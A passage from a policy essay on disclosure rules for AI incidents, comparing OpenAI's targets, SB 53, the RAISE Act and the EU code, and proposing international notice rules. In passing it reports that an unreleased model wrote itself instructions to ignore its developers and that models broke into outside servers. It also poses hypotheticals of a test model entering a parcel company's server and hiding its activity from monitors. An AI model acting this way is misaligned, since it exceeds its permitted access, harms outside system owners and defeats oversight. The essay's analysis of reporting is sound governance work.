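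But the deadlines apply where outsiders need them least. In another of the six cases, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* reports 27 affected summaries. Researchers would like to know about that quickly, but nobody outside OpenAI had a server to repair. By contrast, the company told reporters that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the complex track, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The Medicare portal case presumably would have too.

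Slow publication can be right in these cases, since a public report might reveal a security hole before its owner has closed it. The owner still needs a private notice, and OpenAI's two targets cover only publication. OpenAI promised the Australian inquiry that it would notify the relevant parties immediately, but this fills the gap only as long as the company keeps its promise. A better framework would set a separate deadline for private notices, counted from when the teams find that a case has affected somebody outside the company.

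Another criticism is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. According to ITPro, any employee can ask for disclosure, but technical staff decide whether it happens. Even staff with good judgement may share the company's interest in a quiet launch. OpenAI also acknowledged that the first six reports did not include all its known cases or cover their full range of severity, so readers can't tell whether it left out the worst ones.

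OpenAI's plans partly address this. According to The Indian Express, the company intends to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. Shared criteria would help outsiders judge a published decision, but OpenAI would still apply them itself. Letting an independent evaluator see every flagged case, including those the teams reject, would be a stronger check and wouldn't require OpenAI to publish anything more.

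California's SB 53 could also make the targets binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and they can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI already publishes a governance framework that covers incident response. If it added the six-day and 12-day targets to the framework it publishes under SB 53, missing one could become a violation. However, companies may promise less if their promises are enforceable.

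### One incident under every rule

Suppose that in February 2027 a Californian developer that has signed the EU code is testing an unreleased model. The model finds a flaw in a Dutch parcel company's server and gets in. It copies nothing, and a monitor alerts the developer's staff, who stop the test within an hour. Nobody is injured and the server keeps working, but the flaw is still there.

| Rule | Must the developer give notice? | To whom | By when |
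|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | No one | No deadline |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | No one | No deadline |
| EU code | Possibly, as a serious cyber security breach | The European AI Office | 5 days after becoming aware |
| Article 73 | No | No one | No deadline |
| US securities rules | Only if the developer is listed and considers the incident material | Investors, through a public filing | 4 business days after deciding that it is material |
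| White House demand | Yes, but without the force of law | The government and the parcel company | Immediately |
| OpenAI's framework, if OpenAI is the developer | OpenAI decides | Possibly the parcel company and the public | No fixed date |

The two state laws don't apply because nobody died or was injured and no catastrophe occurred. Article 73 doesn't apply because the model isn't a high-risk system on the European market.

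The EU code is the hardest to apply. Its five-day category covers serious cyber security breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, and a developer could argue that a brief entry in which the model took nothing isn't serious. The developer could also point out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by Kodama and Chen, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. But under the code, signatories should assess their models' risks before release, which would make little sense if the code covered nothing that happens in testing. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about its agents' use of the wiki, so at least one developer has chosen to report activity during testing. A cautious company would report within five days and let the AI Office decide whether the report was needed.

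So the law might not require anyone to tell the parcel company about the incident. The company may have its own reporting duties under the EU's cyber security rules, but those deadlines run from when it becomes aware of the incident, and so far only the developer is aware.

Small changes to the facts would change the answers. If the model had hidden its activity from the developer's monitors in a way that pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe, SB 53 could require a report within 15 days and the RAISE Act one within 72 hours. If the entry had seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, the EU code would allow two days to report it. If the model had copied customers' addresses, the parcel company might have to warn the customers, but only once it learned of the theft.

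Read literally, California's 24-hour rule might not have applied even if the server had controlled hospital equipment. The rule covers a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death, and a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only once it has killed or injured someone. A developer that called the hospital anyway would be doing the right thing, but the law should make this duty clear.

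### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of lessons and warnings among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it represents the companies that would have to send the reports.

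The distinction is useful because each activity needs different rules. Companies will share less if everything they mention to a rival or an official could start a legal process. The Forum's members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. They may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum reports that this has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't describe the improvements.

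The Forum wants precise triggers for mandatory reports, because serious cases could get lost if the law required developers to report every anomaly and near miss. It would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. The Dutch hypothetical shows the weakness of that idea, because a developer may consider an entry in which the model copied nothing a near miss, while the parcel company considers it an intrusion through a hole that anyone else could use.

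A reporting trigger can be precise without setting a high threshold. A trigger based on the effect on outsiders is about as precise as "death of a person", because a developer's staff can usually check their logs to see whether a model has entered someone else's system. It would produce more reports than SB 53 does, but far fewer than a rule covering every fabricated citation.

The Forum also warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident, because such deadlines produce unreliable reports. This is a fair objection to requiring a full report within 72 hours, but not to requiring companies to report in stages.

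In the Forum's terms, notifying an affected party is mainly part of incident response, because its purpose is to limit the harm. The Forum's summary lists affected parties under response and regulators under reporting. So far, lawmakers have set deadlines for reporting to regulators. The Forum rightly adds that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the capacity to act on the report. The owner of a server can act on a report in ways that an emergency office in California can't.

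A fixed order for notifying outside parties of an AI incident could start with the affected party, within hours. The developer would tell the national authority within a day or so, in time for the authority to warn other organisations with the same flaw, and would send fuller reports as it established the facts. The public would hear once the owner of the affected system had fixed the flaw, or after a set time limit if the owner never did.

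### When another government should hear

None of the four rules obliges a developer or its government to warn a country outside the territory where the rule applies. Older dangers, such as nuclear accidents, have international rules for this. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 for more than two days, by which time a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if a release of radiation may cross a border and could affect their safety.

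The rules on disease have a more detailed threshold. Under the International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak. It must then notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
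- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Requiring two answers keeps out most routine outbreaks without making officials wait until they are certain.

An AI version might use four questions: Has a model entered or altered a system in another country? Could other people use the same flaw? Could copies of the model still repeat the behaviour? Is the developer unable to establish what the model did? Two yes answers would require notice to the other country's government within 24 hours.

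This invented test would have required an international notice about the Medicare break-in on the day OpenAI documented it, because the portal was in Australia and anyone on the internet could have used the flaw. It would also require one in the Dutch hypothetical, but not for the tip in Philadelphia, which crossed no border. Governments would have to agree on who received the notices. Under the health rules, every country names an office that others can reach at any hour. That would be much better than a public inbox that staff check once a day.

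If a developer sends these notices through its own government, an intelligence agency might prefer to keep a flaw in a foreign system secret and use it. The developer should therefore tell the affected party directly at the same time as it tells its government, with the message between governments as an additional safeguard.

### Confidentiality, security and fear of reporting

A developer's strongest reason for secrecy is usually an open security flaw. This justifies sending fewer details to fewer people, but it doesn't justify hiding the flaw from the one person who can fix it. The server's owner needs the technical details. The national authority can manage at first with the type of software and the seriousness of the flaw, and the public can be told later. Authorities should also consider what they store, because a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would be very attractive to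 a hacker. In California, only officials who need developers' reports on the internal use of their models can see them, according to CounselStack's copy of the law.

If a report is confidential and only officials see it, the public can't judge whether the developer reported promptly or whether the officials did anything about it. The public could learn a good deal from an annual count of reports and the average delay between discovery and notice, and publishing these figures wouldn't identify any servers.

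Mandatory notice could also discourage staff from reporting problems inside the company, because managers may prefer that engineers flag fewer cases if each flag starts a legal deadline. Suppose 100 incidents a year affect outsiders and staff flag 90 of them. Under a voluntary policy, the company notifies the affected party in 40% of flagged cases, or 36 parties. If a mandatory rule raised that rate to 95%, the company would notify more parties than before as long as staff still flagged at least 38 cases. Flags would therefore have to fall by more than half before the rule reduced the number of outsiders notified.

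The figures are invented, and the measure doesn't account for the fact that when nobody flags a case, nobody inside the company investigates it. Even a smaller fall in flags could therefore do harm, so the start of the reporting deadline shouldn't depend only on an employee's decision to speak up. If an automated monitor records that a model has entered an outside system, the deadline can run from that alert, and no engineer has to feel responsible for starting it.

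SB 53 forbids retaliation against California staff responsible for managing risk who report a serious danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report anonymously within the company and a monthly update on what it has done in response. But the law does not list outside evaluators or affected parties as recipients, so an engineer who phoned the parcel company directly could not count on this protection.

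Companies want protection too, and the White House's proposal to limit liability could make them less afraid to report. If that protection applied to everyone, it would also cover a company that waited three months to report an incident. Agencies could offer it only to companies that told the affected party within a fixed time, such as 24 hours after discovery. A developer's lawyers would then have a reason to favor early notice, even while the facts were incomplete.
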